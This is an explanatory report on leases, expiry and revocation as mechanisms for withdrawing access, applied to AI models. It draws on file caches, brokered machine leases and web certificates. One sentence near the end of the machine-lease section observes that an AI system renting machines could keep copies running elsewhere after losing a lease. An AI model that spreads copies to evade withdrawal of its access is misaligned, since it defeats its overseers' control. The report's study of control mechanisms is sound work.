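# Time-limited leases and revocation as a way to control access to AI models

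## What a lease is, and how the first ones worked (1989)

In computing, a lease is a grant of specified rights over something for a limited time. The rights end when the time runs out, unless whoever granted them extends the lease. Two computer scientists at Stanford University introduced the idea in 1989 to keep copies of files consistent across a network, and engineers have since built it into locks, databases and file systems. AI developers now face a similar question about whether they can grant access to a model for a limited time and then take it back.

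Much of the answer depends on who has the model's weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the mathematical parameters that let a model turn inputs into outputs. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on machines it controls and lets users send requests over a network. This is roughly what *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) calls a closed model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them after that.

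The party given access may itself be a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "AI agent" to mean an AI that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or handing work to other agents. A customer might lease the use of an agent, which might in turn hold a lease on the customer's mailbox.

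*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989), the paper that introduced the idea, defines a lease as a contract under which the holder has "specified rights over property" for a set period. The party that issues the lease is the grantor, and the period for which it is valid is its term. Renewal extends a lease before it ends. Expiry ends it when the term runs out, with no further action by the grantor, while revocation ends it early and requires some action. For example, a hotel key card that opens a room until noon on the day of departure expires at noon, but the hotel can revoke it the evening before if the guest stops paying. In both cases, the lock in the door keeps the guest out. The lock is the enforcement point, and a lease does little to control access if the enforcement point is in the wrong place.

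### The file cache

Gray and Cheriton were working with V, a system of networked workstations that fetched their files from a shared server. Fetching a file over the network every time is slow, so each workstation kept copies of files it had used in a local store, the cache. If someone then changed a file on the server, a workstation could go on using the old version. Gray and Cheriton wanted users to see exactly what they would see if only one copy of each file existed. Existing systems designed to guarantee this either relied on messages always reaching all the caches, and so failed when the network did, or made the cache check with the server before every read, which lost most of the speed gained by caching.

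In the 1989 paper's example, somebody is preparing a document on a workstation without a disk. When the user runs latex, a typesetting program, the workstation fetches the program file from the server, which also sends a lease with a term of, say, 10 seconds. The lease is the server's promise to let nobody change the file during those 10 seconds unless this workstation approves. Five seconds later the user runs latex again. The workstation's cache has the file and a valid lease, so it uses its copy without contacting the server. If the user runs latex a third time after the 10 seconds are up, the cache must first ask the server to extend the lease, and it gets the new version if the file has changed.

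Now an administrator installs a new version of latex. The server delays the write and requests approval from every leaseholder. Each leaseholder discards its copy when it approves. If a workstation has crashed or lost its network connection and can't reply, the server waits at most 10 seconds for that workstation's lease to expire, then performs the write. While a write is waiting, the server grants no new leases on the file, because a steady stream of readers could otherwise delay the write forever.

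A crash of the server itself is a little harder to handle, because the server may lose its record of leases it must still honour. The simple solution is to store only the longest term it has granted and delay all writes for that long after a restart.

A grant in this design can already end by revocation or by expiry. The request for approval is a revocation, but it needs the holder's cooperation. Expiry is the fallback, and it needs no message, so a broken network cannot stop it. The Andrew file system, another design of the time, had no such fallback. As Gray and Cheriton describe it, Andrew in effect gave out leases with an infinite term and relied on the server to notify caches of changes. If the notice could not get through, the server allowed the change anyway, and the disconnected workstation could go on using the old file without knowing it had changed. Andrew limited the damage by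 having the workstation check in every ten minutes.

The 1989 paper describes a variant without revocation messages for files that are widely read but rarely changed, such as commands and libraries. The server periodically renews the leases on whole directories of these files by broadcasting to all workstations. To replace a file, the server leaves it out of the next broadcast and waits for every lease on it to expire. It doesn't need to keep a list of who holds the leases. In the paper's trace of V, such files accounted for almost half of all reads and none of the writes.

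The server enforces the rule about writes, since it has the master copy and can refuse to change it. The rule about reads, that nobody may use a cached copy after expiry, is enforced inside the workstation. When the lease on latex runs out, the bytes of the program are still in the workstation's memory, and the cache checks with the server before using them because it was programmed to.

### Choosing the term

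The holder always gets slightly less time than the grantor gives. Gray and Cheriton write the effective term at the cache as

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2 m_proc) − ε)

Here t_s is the term the server grants, m_prop is the time a message spends travelling, and m_proc is the time a machine needs to process it, counted twice because both the sender and the receiver do so. The symbol ε is an allowance for disagreement between the two clocks. With made-up values of 10 seconds for the term, one millisecond each for m_prop and m_proc, and a tenth of a second for ε, the cache gets 9.897 seconds. With a term of 50 milliseconds, the subtraction gives a negative number, so t_c is zero. Such a lease is worse than none, because it still makes writers wait without benefiting readers.

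How much traffic does a given term cost? Let N workstations each read the file R times a second and write it W times a second, and let S be the number of caches that share the file when a write comes. One renewal takes two messages, a request and a reply. It pays for the read that triggered it and for the R t_c further reads that the workstation can expect to make during the term. Renewals therefore load the server with 2NR / (1 + R t_c) messages a second. A write to a shared file costs S messages: one request for approval that the server sends to all holders at once, and S − 1 replies, since the writer need not approve its own write. All the writes together come to NSW messages a second, and the total is

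2NR / (1 + R t_c) + NSW

The measurements came from a workstation that was recompiling the V file server, where R was 0.864 reads a second. Nobody else was writing, so only the renewal part counts. With a term of 10 seconds, and ignoring a few milliseconds of message time, 1 + R t_c is 1 + 8.64, or 9.64. The server handles 1/9.64 of the messages it would handle if the cache checked before every read, which is about 10%, the figure that Gray and Cheriton report. Putting other terms into the same formula gives this:

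| Term | Renewal traffic left, compared with checking at every read | Longest wait for an unreachable holder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | none |
| 1 second | 54% | 1 second |
| 5 seconds | 19% | 5 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 10% | 10 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 3.7% | 30 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 0.4% | 5 minutes |

Nearly all of the saving comes from the first few seconds of the term, while the wait keeps growing in proportion to the term. In the trace, consistency checks made up 30% of the server's traffic at a term of zero, and a 10-second lease cut total traffic by 27%, to within 4.5% of what an infinite term would achieve. Long leases also lead to what the paper calls false sharing, where a writer has to wait for, or at least contact, a holder that no longer uses the file but still has a lease on it.

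When caches share a file, a lease lowers the total load only if 2R is larger than SW, that is, if the file gets enough reads for each write. The effective term t_c must also be longer than 1/(R(α − 1)), where α is 2R/SW. For example, if ten caches share a file and each reads it twenty times as often as it writes it, α is 4, and at the measured reading rate any effective term above about 0.4 seconds lowers the load. On a network where a round trip takes 100 milliseconds, the 1989 paper calculates that a 10-second term makes responses 10.1% slower than an infinite one would, and a 30-second term 3.6% slower, so a grantor with distant holders has some reason to grant longer terms.

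The evidence behind these figures is thin by present standards. It comes from one short trace from one client, and the paper calculates the effects of sharing without observing any. It also acknowledges little experience with leases in actual operation. But a simulation driven by the trace came close to the formula, and where the two differed, the simulation showed a greater advantage for short terms because real programs read files in bursts. The general trade-off hardly depends on the details of V, since shorter terms require the grantor to handle more renewals and longer terms make it wait longer.

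### How long a withdrawal takes

The waiting is a nuisance in a file system, but its length is the main quantity of interest for somebody who wants to control access. This report calls it the withdrawal delay, meaning the time between the decision to end access and the moment use stops.

For an honest holder it has a simple bound. Say the grantor issued the latest lease at time g, with term t_s, and decides at a later time d to end the access. From then on it refuses renewal. The lease still has g + t_s − d to run, and the holder stops when its own clock has counted out the term. If the clocks can disagree by at most ε over that period, then

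withdrawal delay ≤ (g + t_s − d) + ε

In the worst case, the holder renewed just before the decision to withdraw access, and the delay is a full term plus the clock error. If the holder renews whenever a lease runs out and the decision falls at a random moment, the delay averages about half a term. A 10-second lease with a clock error of 0.1 seconds guarantees that access ends within 10.1 seconds. A 24-hour lease guarantees only that it ends within about a day, which is a long time if the holder is misusing it.

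The grantor can try to shorten this delay by sending a revocation. In *Bodega* (2025), a design for replicated data stores, the grantor sends a revoke message and, if the holder does not respond, waits for the term plus the permitted clock deviation. If the holder answers, the delay shrinks to roughly one network round trip. The grantor cannot count on an answer, so the bound above is the only delay it can guarantee in advance.

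### Clocks that run wrong

The bound includes a clock error, whose effect depends on which clock is wrong and in which direction. If the server's clock runs slow or the workstation's runs fast, the lease expires on the workstation first. The workstation then renews earlier than necessary, which only gives the server some extra messages to handle. If the server's clock runs fast or the workstation's runs slow, the lease expires on the server first, and the server may allow a write while the workstation is still using the lease. Gray and Cheriton thought such faults were much rarer than crashes and easy to detect by adding timestamps to messages.

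The two clocks need not show the same time of day. It is enough that they tick at nearly the same speed, since the server can express the term as a duration. Trencséni (2026), in *PaxosLease Revisited*, works out the exact condition for a protocol in which a majority of several machines grants the lease, so that no single server has to stay up. Let every clock be within a fraction ρ of the true rate, and call the holder's duration D_P and the grantor's D_A. A slow clock can stretch the holder's term to D_P/(1 − ρ) in real time, and a fast one can shrink the grantor's to D_A/(1 + ρ). The holder must always stop first, so

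D_P (1 + ρ) ≤ D_A (1 − ρ)

If clocks may run up to 1% fast or slow, the grantors of a 10-second lease must wait 10.2 seconds. They don't need to allow for message delay, because the holder starts its timer when it sends the first request, before any grantor starts one. *LeaseGuard* (2025), a lease design for another family of replicated systems, uses the same method. However, one of its features lets a new leader serve reads under the previous leader's lease, and that feature needs clocks whose error against true time has a known limit.

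The rule is short, but programmers still get it wrong. Trencséni re-examined Keyspace and ScalienDB, two open-source databases he had helped write around the original version of his protocol. Every lease timer in them read the wall clock, which can jump forwards or backwards when someone adjusts it. In another place, the code subtracted one unsigned number from another, and the result could wrap around, causing a machine to activate a lease that had already expired. A model checker, a program that tries every sequence of events in a small version of a system, also found cases where a lease had two owners at once even though no clock was wrong. He did not reproduce these failures on the running databases, so they are faults in the design and the source code, and his findings don't show whether any user ever encountered one.

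### Holders that wake up late

Even with an accurate clock, a program cannot check whether its lease has expired while it is paused. Kleppmann (2016) describes a program that obtains a lease on a file in shared storage, reads the file, and is suspended just before writing it back. Many language runtimes sometimes pause a program to reclaim memory, usually for a moment but occasionally for minutes. By the time the program resumes, its lease has expired and another client has the file. The first program then writes to the file without detecting the change. HBase, a widely used database, had this bug.

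Checking the lease just before writing does not solve the problem, because the program can pause between the check and the write. Even without a pause, the program can send a write while the lease is valid and the network can deliver it after the lease expires. Kleppmann cites an incident at the software host GitHub in which packets took about 90 seconds to arrive.

Having the storage do the checking does work. Each time the lock service grants the lease, it also issues a number, called a fencing token, that is one higher than the last. The client must attach this number to every write. In Kleppmann's example, client 1 gets 33, then pauses so long that its lease expires. Client 2 gets 34 and writes. When client 1 resumes and sends its write with 33, the storage rejects it because it has already accepted a write with 34. The maintainers of etcd, an open-source data store, distribute two small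 programs that reproduce the failure and this fix.

The technique is older than that name. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes how programmers at Google sent the count of lock acquisitions with each write and added a test to the file server that rejected any write whose count was too low. Chubby, Google's lock service, also offered a fuller version, a string called a sequencer that contained the lock's name, mode and number. For services that could not check sequencers, Chubby had a cruder measure, which Burrows calls imperfect. When a lock's holder disappeared, Chubby stopped anyone else from taking the lock for up to one minute, to give any stray messages time to arrive.

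Fencing has a gap that matters little for locks but does matter for withdrawing access. Storage that only compares numbers rejects a write with 33 because it has already received 34. If the grantor ends client 1's lease and gives the file to nobody else, there is no 34, and a late write with 33 goes through. Blocking that write requires another way to inform the storage that the lease has ended. Burrows provides one by letting a server check a sequencer against its own up-to-date copy of Chubby's records instead of against the highest number it has received. This requires a standing connection to the lock service, the sort of dependence that leases were supposed to reduce.

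Still, fencing differs from the 1989 cache because it moves enforcement from the lease holder to the resource. A holder that has stalled or wrongly treats its lease as valid can no longer do damage, provided that its actions have to pass through the resource. A workstation that runs its own stored copy of latex sends no requests, so a token can't stop it.

### Holders that follow the protocol

Gray and Cheriton claim that leases keep files consistent through lost messages, broken networks and crashes of the client or the server, but only when the failures are non-Byzantine. In a Byzantine failure, a component behaves arbitrarily, and may send false messages or ignore the rules on purpose. The design therefore covers a machine that stops or cannot be reached, but not one that deliberately keeps using a file after its lease expires. This limit was reasonable in 1989, because a workstation that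 ignored an expired lease would mostly have harmed its own user, for example by running an old version of latex.

The assumption was still in use in 2026, when Trencséni put it first in his list of limitations. He adds that if a running machine is suspended or moved, it can resume after the lease has expired and keep acting as the owner.

*T-Lease* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021) examines how leases can fail when an attacker controls the holder's machine. The leased program runs in an enclave, a region of the processor whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read, but the operator can still tamper with the clock. The operator can interrupt the program, set the processor's time counter back, and resume the program, so that the lease never seems to end. The operator can also run everything in a virtual machine and slow the counter down, or freeze the program just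 after it confirms that its lease is valid, so that it sends its result after the lease has expired. A separate security chip with its own clock does not solve the problem, because its readings pass through the operating system, which can delay them.

Their remedy relies on the fact that every way of tampering with the counter requires an interrupt. The program detects interrupts, checks the counter's speed by timing instructions that the attacker cannot slow down or speed up, and puts the lease check and the output in one transaction, which the processor cancels if an interrupt arrives in between. The overhead was at most about 5% in most of their tests. The design requires a processor without flaws and does not cover side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from an enclave by observing, for example, its timing.

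The 1989 design has none of these mechanisms for making a holder stop on time. A grantor that doesn't also own the machine on which the leased thing runs can only refuse renewals and writes. Otherwise, it relies on the holder's own software to stop when the term ends.

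## Leasing machines through a broker (2003 to 2006)

Researchers at Duke University and several partners built two systems, SHARP in 2003 and Shirako in 2006, for leasing whole computers among organisations that did not fully trust one another. The owner keeps the computer during the lease and can shut it down when the term ends, even if the leaseholder wants to continue. In the 1989 design, the leased file was on a workstation that had to stop using it voluntarily.

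The immediate problem was overcrowding. *SHARP* (Fu, Chase and colleagues, 2003) describes it on PlanetLab, a shared test network that had 160 machines at 65 locations in July 2003. Users could request a share of any machine but could not reserve one. In the days before a conference deadline in March 2003, researchers struggled to find free machines or get stable results. Because nobody could predict how much computing power they would get, everybody had a reason to ask for more than they needed. Those whose experiments failed because of the overload often ran them again, which added to the load.

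A central manager could have handed out reservations, but every owner would have had to give it control of their machines. PlanetLab already required something close to this. Irwin (2007), in *An Operating System Architecture for Networked Server Infrastructure*, notes that a site joined PlanetLab by permanently giving up control of at least two machines. He argues that owners will keep contributing only if they can lend spare machines and take them back later.

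### The site, the broker and the service manager

*Sharing Networked Resources with Brokered Leases* (Irwin, Chase and colleagues, 2006) presented Shirako, a toolkit based on SHARP's design. Both systems divide the work among three kinds of program. A site authority acts for the organisation that owns the machines. A service manager acts for the guest, the application that will run on them, such as a shop's website. A broker, which the 2003 SHARP paper mostly calls an agent, collects offers from sites and decides the number and type of machines each guest gets, when it gets them, and from which site.

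The site still decides how many machines to offer, through which brokers and for how long, and it picks the particular machines that a guest receives. It also makes the final decision on whether the guest receives them, because the broker issues only tickets, which the service manager must exchange for a lease at the site.

Fu and colleagues compare this to air travel, where a passenger must exchange a booking for a boarding pass. A ticket is a soft claim, meaning the holder will probably get the machines. The site may reject it, or grant only some of the machines or part of the time, depending on conditions when the ticket arrives. A lease is a hard claim to particular machines, which the site guarantees for the whole term unless something fails.

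### One lease from start to finish

Suppose a site has 100 identical servers and is willing to lend 60 of them next week. It signs a ticket that gives a broker control of 60 servers of that type for that week. A web shop expects a busy Tuesday, so its service manager asks the broker for ten servers from Tuesday noon to Wednesday noon. In Shirako, the service manager can mark the request as elastic if it will accept fewer machines, or as deferrable if it will accept a later start.

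The broker approves the request and signs a ticket that states the type, the number, the interval and the service manager's public key. The service manager sends this ticket to the site. If the site accepts the ticket, it chooses ten servers and runs a procedure called setup on each. Setup writes a disk image with an operating system the guest chose from a list, installs the guest's public key and boots the machine. The site issues the lease once all ten are ready. The service manager then runs its own procedure, join, which logs in to the new machines and adds them to the shop's website.

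Obtaining a lease and setting up a machine takes little time compared with a lease of several hours. In a test of the SHARP prototype on PlanetLab, Fu and colleagues measured 1.15 seconds to obtain a ticket through three brokers and 0.63 seconds to exchange it for a lease. Creating a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the physical one with others, took another 2 seconds from a preloaded configuration and usually 15 to 60 seconds without preloading.

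To keep the servers after Wednesday noon, the service manager must get a new ticket from the broker, marked as an extension of the old one, and exchange it at the site before the lease ends. The guest then stays on the same machines, and nobody has to prepare them again. Either the broker or the site can prevent a renewal by refusing to issue or honour the ticket.

If the lease is not renewed, the service manager is supposed to run a procedure called leave, which shuts the application down in an orderly way. The site then runs teardown. Irwin describes teardown of a virtual machine as destroying the machine and deleting its disk image.

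### Passing a claim on

Tickets can go through several hands. A broker may split its 60 servers among other brokers, who may split their shares again. Each time, the party that passes on a share signs a record called a claim, which names the new holder and identifies the parent claim from which the share comes. For a claim c with parent p to be valid, the resource type must be the same, and the following must also hold:

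issuer(c) = holder(p)

count(c) ≤ count(p)

start(p) ≤ start(c) ≤ end(c) ≤ end(p)

A complete ticket contains every claim in the chain, starting with one that the site signed. The site can therefore check a ticket without contacting the brokers or knowing the final holder beforehand. A thief who copies a ticket can't use it without the holder's private key. The holder can't use it twice either, because the site keeps a record of each claim it has honoured until that claim expires.

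The third condition, that nobody in the chain can pass on more time than they have, is the most useful one for an owner who wants the machines back. Once the week is over, every ticket derived from the site's original grant has expired, no matter how many brokers have subdivided the grant or who holds the tickets. The site doesn't need to find or notify the holders.

But the site has little control over who uses its machines. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot prevent a careless broker from giving a ticket to somebody malicious. It can only limit how many machines that person gets and for how long.

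### Promising the same machines twice

The second condition compares each claim only with its parent. It doesn't limit the sum of a broker's claims, so a broker can promise more machines than it has, which SHARP permits on purpose. The oversubscription degree is the number of units a broker has promised divided by the number it holds.

Suppose a broker holds a ticket for 100 servers and gives tickets for all 100 to each of two partners, East and West. Its oversubscription degree is 200/100, or 200%. If East's customers claim 45 servers and West's claim 50, the site grants all 95. If West's customers claim 70 instead, the total is 115. Assuming each customer's ticket is for one server, the site grants the first 100 and rejects the last 15.

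The site can also identify which broker oversold. It stores the claims as a tree, and when a ticket arrives, it adds the ticket's number of servers to the parent claim, then to that claim's parent, and so on up to the site's original grant. Suppose East's customers have taken their 45 servers and West's customers now present their 56th ticket. West's claim stands at 56 out of 100, so West is within its limit. The first broker's claim stands at 101 out of 100, so that broker is accountable. The site returns the rejected ticket with a signed refusal and the claims it has already honoured, which together prove that the conflict was real. The customer can use this proof to seek compensation from the broker, or show it to others. Fu and colleagues suggest treating a refusal without such proof as evidence against the site.

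An honest broker might promise the same machines twice because some ticket holders never turn up, and some brokers crash or have too few customers. Fu and colleagues measured the effect with 41 PlanetLab machines, one of which acted as a site with 50 units to lend. The site divided its tickets between two brokers. Ten service managers requested one unit at a time for 200 seconds. Three of them made 90% of the requests, and those requests all happened to go to the same broker.

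Without oversubscription, each broker had tickets for 25 units. Raising demand from 50% to 150% of the site's capacity increased the share of units in use only from 46.2% to 57.4%, because one broker ran out of tickets while the other was largely idle. With an oversubscription degree of 200%, either broker could promise all 50 units, and use of the site rose with demand. However, the site began to reject some tickets, which it had not done at degrees of 100% or 150%.

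In another run, with requests spread evenly and demand at 125% of capacity, the researchers killed one of the two brokers after 300 seconds. Without oversubscription, use of the site fell to 50%. At an oversubscription degree of 150%, it recovered to 75%, the share for which the surviving broker held tickets, and at 200% it returned to nearly 100%. This was one small network with artificial requests, so the percentages are weak evidence about other systems. But the experiment shows that soft claims keep a failed broker from locking up machines until its tickets expire.

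### How long a machine lease should last

A machine lease has to be longer than the few seconds that were enough for a file, because a machine takes time to prepare. Irwin and colleagues call the part of the term that the guest can actually use the fidelity of the lease. Counting only the setup time s in a term t, it is

fidelity = 1 − s/t

In their tests, the site took about 35 seconds to configure a virtual machine when it could clone the disk image on a storage server. Physical machines took longer, and their setup times varied more. The table applies the formula to 35 seconds and to a made-up setup time of five minutes.

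| Term | Usable share with 35 seconds of setup | Usable share with 5 minutes of setup |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 94.2% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 99.0% | 91.7% |
| 12 hours | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 1 day | 99.96% | 99.7% |
| 7 days | 99.99% | 99.95% |

Longer leases waste less time, though most of the savings come from the first increases in length. They also make it harder to move machines to where people need them. Irwin and colleagues tested this in an emulation that ran the real code for the brokers, sites and service managers, using a simulated clock and 140 simulated machines at two sites. To represent demand, they took a month of processor load from a large shopping website, smoothed it and converted it into a number of machines. Every five minutes, a service manager requested leases to match that number.

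The mismatch was measured as a root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the month's average squared difference between machines needed and machines requested. The error was 22.17 machines with one-day terms and 50.85 with seven-day terms, or about 16% and 36% of the 140 machines available. The service manager could request more machines at any time, but it had to keep those requested for a busy afternoon until the term ended.

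Then they added a second guest, a cluster for batch computing jobs whose demand came from a real cluster at Duke. The website had priority when the two competed for machines. Its error was 12.57 with 12-hour terms and 30.70 with three-day terms. With the longer terms, one guest sometimes had idle machines while the other had too few, and some short peaks in demand went unserved. The batch cluster did about equally badly with both terms, at 23.20 and 22.17. (The last figure is identical to the website's one-day error in the first experiment, which may be a coincidence or a slip in the paper.)

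The experiment uses one month of data from each guest, and RMSE doesn't distinguish between a shortage and an excess. RMSE also can't be used to choose the best term, since that depends on what idle machines and unserved customers cost. Still, as one would expect, short terms match demand better, and they also let an owner who cares about control get machines back quickly.

Setup time is a weaker argument for long terms than the table suggests, because a renewal skips setup. A guest that stays for a week on one-hour leases is set up only once. The renewals still have to be processed, but this took the prototype little time. Irwin and colleagues calculated that, with all the programs on one server, 24 one-hour leases covering a total of 240 machines had an overhead of about two seconds per hour, even though all the machines were reassigned every hour. With a single lease for all 240 machines,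 network messages and a separate directory for storing records raised the overhead to about 122 seconds, which they treat as the shortest term the prototype could sustain at full load.

### Teardown without consent

The main change since 1989 is that the site can take a machine back even if the holder ignores the end of its lease. The guest's service manager runs join and leave, but the site runs setup and teardown with its own trusted software. The site controls how a physical machine boots. For a virtual machine, it controls the hypervisor, the software that creates and destroys virtual machines. Root access, the highest privilege within an operating system, doesn't give the guest control of the hypervisor as long as the isolation between them holds.

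If the term ends and the service manager has not run `leave`, the site can start teardown whether or not the guest is ready. Irwin calls this an abort protocol, a name he takes from Exokernel, an earlier operating system. The site both grants the lease and enforces it, so expiry no longer depends on the holder being honest.

The holder's clock matters much less as well. If the site refuses renewal and tears the machine down as soon as the term is over, the bound from the file cache becomes

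withdrawal delay ≤ (g + t_s − d) + t_down

where g is again the start of the lease, t_s its term and d the time of the decision, and t_down is the time that teardown takes. All the times are on the site's clock. The allowance for clock error has disappeared, since a guest whose clock runs slow will simply lose the machine earlier than it expected.

The new arrangement has a weakness that the file cache lacked, because it depends on the site to carry out teardown, whereas a cache stopped using a file even if the server had crashed. Irwin describes what happens when each of the three programs fails. If the broker fails, the guest can't renew and loses its machines in an orderly way as the leases run out. If the service manager fails, the guest also loses them, but without a chance to shut down properly. If the site authority fails, the guests keep the machines they have, because the program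 that would take them away isn't running.

A site may also delay teardown on purpose. Irwin lets the owner destroy a machine as soon as the lease ends or wait until somebody else needs it. Waiting is sensible when the purpose is to share computers, because it gives a crashed broker or service manager time to recover. But when the purpose is to withdraw access, waiting lets the leaseholder keep using the machine after the lease has ended.

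### Ending a lease early

The bound above still includes the rest of the term, which can be up to a week with seven-day leases. Shirako has no quick way to shorten it. The two sides can agree to change the number of machines when they renew a lease, but the change takes effect only when the current term ends. Irwin's thesis explicitly excludes revocation before expiry from its scope.

SHARP did not support revocation of keys or certificates either. Even if a broker learns that a customer's key has been compromised, the customer's tickets remain valid until they expire or somebody notifies the site. Fu and colleagues outline a fix in which every broker that gave the customer tickets notifies the relevant sites. Each site then keeps the key on a revocation list until the last claim issued to that key expires. Fu and colleagues assume that sites have some other way to detect and remove guests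 that misuse a legitimately leased machine, for example to attack somebody else's computer.

A site could probably end a lease early, since its power to tear down a machine doesn't depend on the date. Its promise to the guest prevents it from doing so, so the site could change the terms to reserve the right to end a lease early for misuse. This would make the lease less valuable to guests, who want to know that nobody will take away their machines in the middle of a job.

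A guest can return machines to the site before its lease ends, but Shirako gives it no way to return the ticket to the broker. The broker, which allocates the machines, therefore can't offer them to anyone else until the original term ends. Irwin and colleagues present this as a limitation of their prototype, and it is one reason long terms did so badly in the emulation.

Irwin and colleagues warn that managers may cheat by manipulating their clocks, and they call accountable clock synchronisation an open problem. A guest has little to gain from this, since it can't keep the machine by slowing its own clock. A site has more to gain, because a fast clock lets it deliver less time than it promised. The holder of a lease therefore has to trust the grantor not to end it too soon. Fu and colleagues leave it to service managers to monitor the sites and check that they deliver what was granted.

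### What the guest takes with it

A guest with root access can read every file on its machine and send copies anywhere on the network while the lease lasts. Teardown then deletes the disk at the site, but not the copies.

Nobody involved saw this as a flaw. A customer who rents a computer wants to keep the results, and the design in Irwin's thesis makes leaving easy. Just before a lease closes, Shirako calls a procedure chosen by the guest, and Irwin gives downloading data as an example. He also lists services that a site could offer its guests, such as downloading the complete disk image, saving a running virtual machine's memory to a file, or moving the whole machine to another site. With the disk and memory, a guest can resume elsewhere from where it stopped.

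Irwin says the leases apply to the resources that host a guest, not to the guest itself. When a lease ends, the site gets back all the processors, memory and disk space it leased out, because an hour of processor time can't be copied. Fu and colleagues rely on the same property when they consider leaked tickets. At worst, the owner loses the use of some machines until the ticket expires. Fu and colleagues contrast this with a leaked permission in an operating system or file system, which can expose sensitive information permanently.

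A lease on a machine controls how long a program can run there, but it does not stop a copy from running elsewhere. A guest with leases at two sites can lose one and keep running at the other. An AI system that rented machines for its own copies could do the same.

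## Expiry against revocation in certificates and access tokens (1998 to 2026)

Shirako's sites could take a machine back because they owned it. On the web, the organisation that issues a certificate controls neither the website that holds it nor the browsers that accept it. The issuer can let the certificate expire or revoke it early, but revocation helps only if browsers receive notice of it. Issuers have used both methods on millions of certificates, and a serious security flaw in 2014 let researchers measure how well revocation worked.

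### Grants that a verifier can check alone

A certificate is a digitally signed statement that ties a name, such as a website's address, to a public key. The website keeps the matching private key secret and uses it to prove that the certificate is its own. The issuer, called a certificate authority, includes an expiry date in the certificate and signs it with the issuer's own private key. Browsers come with the public keys of trusted authorities, so they can check the signature and the expiry date without contacting the issuer.

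A signed access token works much the same way. When somebody logs in to an online service, a login server issues a short, signed piece of data containing the user's identity, permissions and an expiry time. The user's program attaches this token to each request, and any machine with the login server's public key can check it. Unlike a copied certificate, which is useless without the private key, many tokens work for anyone who has a copy.

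A dishonest holder gains nothing by keeping an expired certificate or token, because the verifier enforces the expiry date. But a verifier that never contacts the issuer will continue to accept a revoked certificate or token until it expires.

### Rivest's case against revocation lists

The established way to revoke a certificate before it expired was to add it to a certificate revocation list, a file signed by the issuer. The issuer publishes a new list at regular intervals, and verifiers are supposed to download it. Rivest argued in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998) that other mechanisms could replace these lists in most cases.

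Rivest's main objection to revocation lists is that the issuer decides how often the list appears, while the verifier bears the risk of accepting a bad certificate. For example, an electronic badge-checker at the door of a sensitive room may need proof of employment that is at most a day old, which a company that publishes its list weekly can't provide. Rivest would let the verifier decide how recent the evidence must be and require the holder to supply it. The simplest way is to get a new certificate, which an employee fired yesterday could not do.

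Rivest also thought that revocation made certificates less useful. A standard certificate is good until it expires unless it is revoked first, so the verifier must always check for a revocation. He preferred a certificate that is "good until the expiration date. Period." He conceded that an issuer might be tempted to choose too long a period, at the verifier's risk, and suggested a compromise with two dates: the issuer guarantees the certificate until the first and expects it to remain good until the second. Between those dates, a verifier can accept the certificate for minor transactions and demand a newer one for important ones.

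Rivest proposed a separate mechanism for stolen keys. Holders would register their keys with a bureau that collects reports of compromise and issues recent "certificates of health" for keys with no such reports. In one of his examples, a customer pays for an online service and then gives the private key to friends. The customer could authorise the service in advance to report such a key, and the bureau might then stop issuing health certificates for it. Access would still end by expiry, once the last health certificate was too old for the service to accept.

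### What website owners did after Heartbleed

Many websites instead had certificates that lasted a year or more, and relied on revocation if something went wrong. On 7 April 2014, the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL. Anyone could send a malformed message to read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, and the server kept no record of it. That memory might include the server's private key. Owners of affected sites had to fix the software, get a new certificate with a new key, and revoke the old certificate. Without the last step, anyone who had stolen the old key could go on impersonating the site.

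Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014), examined 628,692 valid certificates from the million most popular web domains and identified 107,712 whose keys the Heartbleed flaw could have exposed. Three weeks after the flaw was announced, only about 10% of the affected sites still had it, but owners had replaced just 26.7% of those 107,712 certificates and revoked fewer than 13%.

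Even owners who replaced a certificate because of Heartbleed often left the old one valid. Zhang and colleagues counted 36,781 such replacements. In 60% of them, the owner did not revoke the old certificate, and some of those certificates would remain valid until 2020. In 4.1% of the replacements, the owner reused the old key, which might have leaked.

About 95% of the revocation lists that the researchers downloaded were less than 24 hours old, so publishing the lists was not the bottleneck. Revocations fell sharply at weekends, which suggests that the delay came from waiting for people to act. The researchers inferred past exposure from the features that each server supported, and nobody could tell which keys had actually leaked. Their percentages therefore measure how owners responded to a possible theft. The response was poor even though the flaw and its remedy were well known.

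Issuers can be slow to revoke as well. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) describes how Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, found a bug in its checks in 2020 and announced that it would revoke over 3 million certificates, but revoked 1.7 million. Issuers have some reason to hesitate, because revoking a certificate that a site still uses can lock out visitors whose browsers check for revocation.

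### Whether browsers checked

A revocation has no effect until a browser acts on it. In *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) collected 5,067,476 website certificates and found that issuers had revoked over 8% of the unexpired ones, up from just over 1% before Heartbleed. They then ran 244 tests on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. Each test used a different arrangement of certificates in which one was revoked or its revocation status was unavailable.

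No desktop browser in its default settings made all the revocation checks it should have. Firefox ignored revocation lists and, for ordinary certificates, checked only the website's own certificate, not those of the authorities behind it. Chrome made hardly any checks except for certificates with "extended validation", for which the issuer investigates the owner more thoroughly. Internet Explorer made the most checks. None of the mobile browsers tested, on iPhones, Android and Windows Phone, checked for revocation.

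Checking whether a certificate had been revoked took time and data, which was a particular problem on phones. The revocation list for the median certificate was 51 kilobytes, and the largest list was 76 megabytes. A browser could instead ask the issuer about a single certificate, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). This took less than a kilobyte, but it delayed the page, typically by up to a quarter of a second, and revealed to the issuer which site the user was visiting. A website can avoid both problems by fetching the signed answer itself and sending it with its certificate, much as Rivest had proposed. Liu and colleagues found that only about 3% of certificates were used solely on servers that did this.

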